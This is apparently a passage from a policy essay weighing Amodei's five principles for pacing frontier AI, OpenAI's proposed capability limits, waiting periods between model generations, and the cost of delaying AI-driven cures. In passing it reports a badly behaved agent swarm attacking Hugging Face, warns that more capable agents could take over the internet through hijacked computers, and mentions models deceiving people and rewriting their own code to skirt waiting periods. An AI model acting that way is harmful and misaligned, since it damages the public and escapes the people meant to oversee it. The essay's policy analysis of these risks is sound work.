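In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological progress, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He argued that even if people will eventually develop every dangerous technology, they may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine, for instance, is far more useful before an engineered virus spreads than afterwards.

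It is hard to know which technologies are protective, a problem Sotala and Yampolskiy also saw in selective funding. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the answers people prefer, came partly from safety research. But it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which helped start the commercial race. Similarly, a model that finds security flaws can protect people by helping software companies repair them, but it endangers people if criminals exploit the flaws first.

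With Mythos Preview, Anthropic dealt with this by giving selected defenders access first. Controlling the order of access is probably more practical than predicting which inventions will be safe, but it works only until a rival has a similar model. Slowing dangerous technology requires a way to make people slow down, so this half of Bostrom's idea is not really an alternative to regulation.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

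Since September 2026, the most prominent alternative to a ban has been what Amodei calls pacing the frontier. One reason he gives is that AI's growing ability to help build new AI has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

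Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. First, companies would let in independent evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

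On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describe them:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks when they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
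- **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Officials could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check each company's safety practices.
- **A waiting period.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
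- **Limits tied to safeguards.** Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

This is extensive regulation. The rules would cover research as well as products, and a government that can block one training run could, in principle, block all of them. Regulators would also still have to define a "frontier" model and a "significant" improvement.

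OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. As in Pachocki's perplexity plan, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold.

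*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman calls this a "high-level idea" and says the limits can rise as confidence in safety increases and human capabilities grow. He doesn't explain how to measure human capabilities. If people count as more capable because they use AI, every new model could raise the limit for the next one.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

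If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait after each one would allow only about four such steps a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would allow 26. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that AI which continuously rewrites its own code could cut the time innovation takes from months to seconds. A waiting period would prevent that if companies obeyed it and every self-modification counted as a new model.

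At a more ordinary pace, the wait would cause much less delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets a company back by w(1 − 1/r) days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. The table shows the total delay over six generations.

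| Waiting period | Research 1.25 times as fast | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17 days | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 60 days | 10 weeks | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90 days | 15 weeks | 9 months | 16 months |

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, even the 90-day wait would add that much time only if each new model sped up research enormously. Anthropic's 14-day wait could add at most 12 weeks over six generations of models.

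The wording also leaves gaps. A company could advance in many small steps, none of which counts as "significant". Anthropic's own wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so it might not apply if the company fell behind. During the wait, Anthropic can use the new model for safety research that is sometimes hard to separate from making models more capable.

### Whether pacing is enough

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this.

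Only Amodei's worry about authoritarian states depends on what other countries do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Anthropic seemed more open to such a pause in June, when, according to Fortune (2026), it favoured one if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call to slow down was genuine.

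Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h in thick fog. He originally took Amodei to be suggesting 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait he thinks 85 would have been fairer. He wants the car to stop. Andrew Yoon of CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reports. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. A waiting period could meet that standard, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks the car is already close to the edge.

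Amodei's best argument for slowing down instead of stopping is that researchers can learn more about the dangers from more capable models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying these dangers in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight. But researchers could keep studying current models during a pause, so this argument favors pacing over a pause only if future models will have faults that today's don't. That seems likely, which is a reason to build them in careful steps, but it also means that each step carries a danger nobody has studied yet.

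The plan depends heavily on the evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but the largest American banks had such supervisors before the 2008 financial crisis, and they didn't prevent it. Mowshowitz says companies aren't giving evaluators the full access that employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily produce risk reports that satisfied the law without following its spirit. If American companies hesitate to share secrets with evaluators they invited, they will presumably resist foreign inspectors more strongly.

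### The companies' interests

Amodei's November essay appeared shortly after Anthropic went public. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), the company had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. It also released two new frontier models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

Pacing suits the leading companies better than a pause would, because they could keep developing and selling models while the law delayed their competitors too. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it wants common standards so that developers can be cautious without falling behind. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulations aimed at a few rich companies let those companies write the rules. He also complains that Amodei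 proposes no check on the officials who would have the power to shut AI down.

Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason to doubt Amodei's proposal, though the proposal could be right even though it suits his company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says in Common Dreams that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says passing his five principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doesn't expect Anthropic to support a strong bill, but says he would gladly change his mind if it did.

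The voluntary steps have required sacrifices, however. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. In Sky TG24's *Anthropic, ecco le cinque regole per un'IA più sicura secondo Amodei* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks extremely significant in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

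### Pacing in one country

Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because one careless company could endanger the public. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An American law would apply to Google, but it may be hard to pass. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything the new Democratic Congress passes.

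An American law would not apply to Chinese laboratories. Amodei would try to slow them by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and by preventing China from using foreign data centres remotely. He also wants American companies to protect their model weights better and stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

By his own figures, this may not be enough. He wants an extra year or two, but says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese ones kept their present pace, the United States would probably lose its lead. His plan therefore works only if the restrictions slow China considerably or China slows down voluntarily. But a permanent block on chip exports would rule out offering China chips in return for slowing down.

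National pacing is still useful for short delays. The United States could slow development by a few months without losing its lead, and this would lower the chance of an accident in the country with the most capable models. A delay of several years would require other countries to take part, and negotiators would then face the same problems of verification and trust as with a treaty.

### The cost of delay

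A delay also harms people who die shortly before a cure arrives, and they gain nothing from the safer AI that comes afterwards. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much a year's delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction to save as many lives as it lost. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save the same number on average, since 0.25 per cent of 8 billion is 20 million. Even if AI could prevent every death, the delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.75 percentage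 points.

This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for delay. Many AI researchers put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Anyone who agrees with them may think a year of safety work could easily reduce that risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

Supporters of faster development can reply that nobody knows whether an extra year would reduce the risk. The delay could increase the risk if a less careful developer took the lead. They can also object to the method, because under it even a very small chance of extinction could justify delaying almost any technology, while people with incurable diseases are certainly dying now.

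On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 200 million deaths and would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points to make up for them. The first year would probably reduce the risk more than the tenth, because researchers would try their most promising ideas first. This favours short delays that governments can renew, unless safety requires decades of work, as Scher and colleagues think it might.

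If people could keep using existing models for medicine, as they could under both the MIRI draft and the hardwired pause, stopping development would deprive patients only of the additional cures that better models might have found. Those cures could still be most of the benefit if Amodei's hopes depend on models far more capable than today's.
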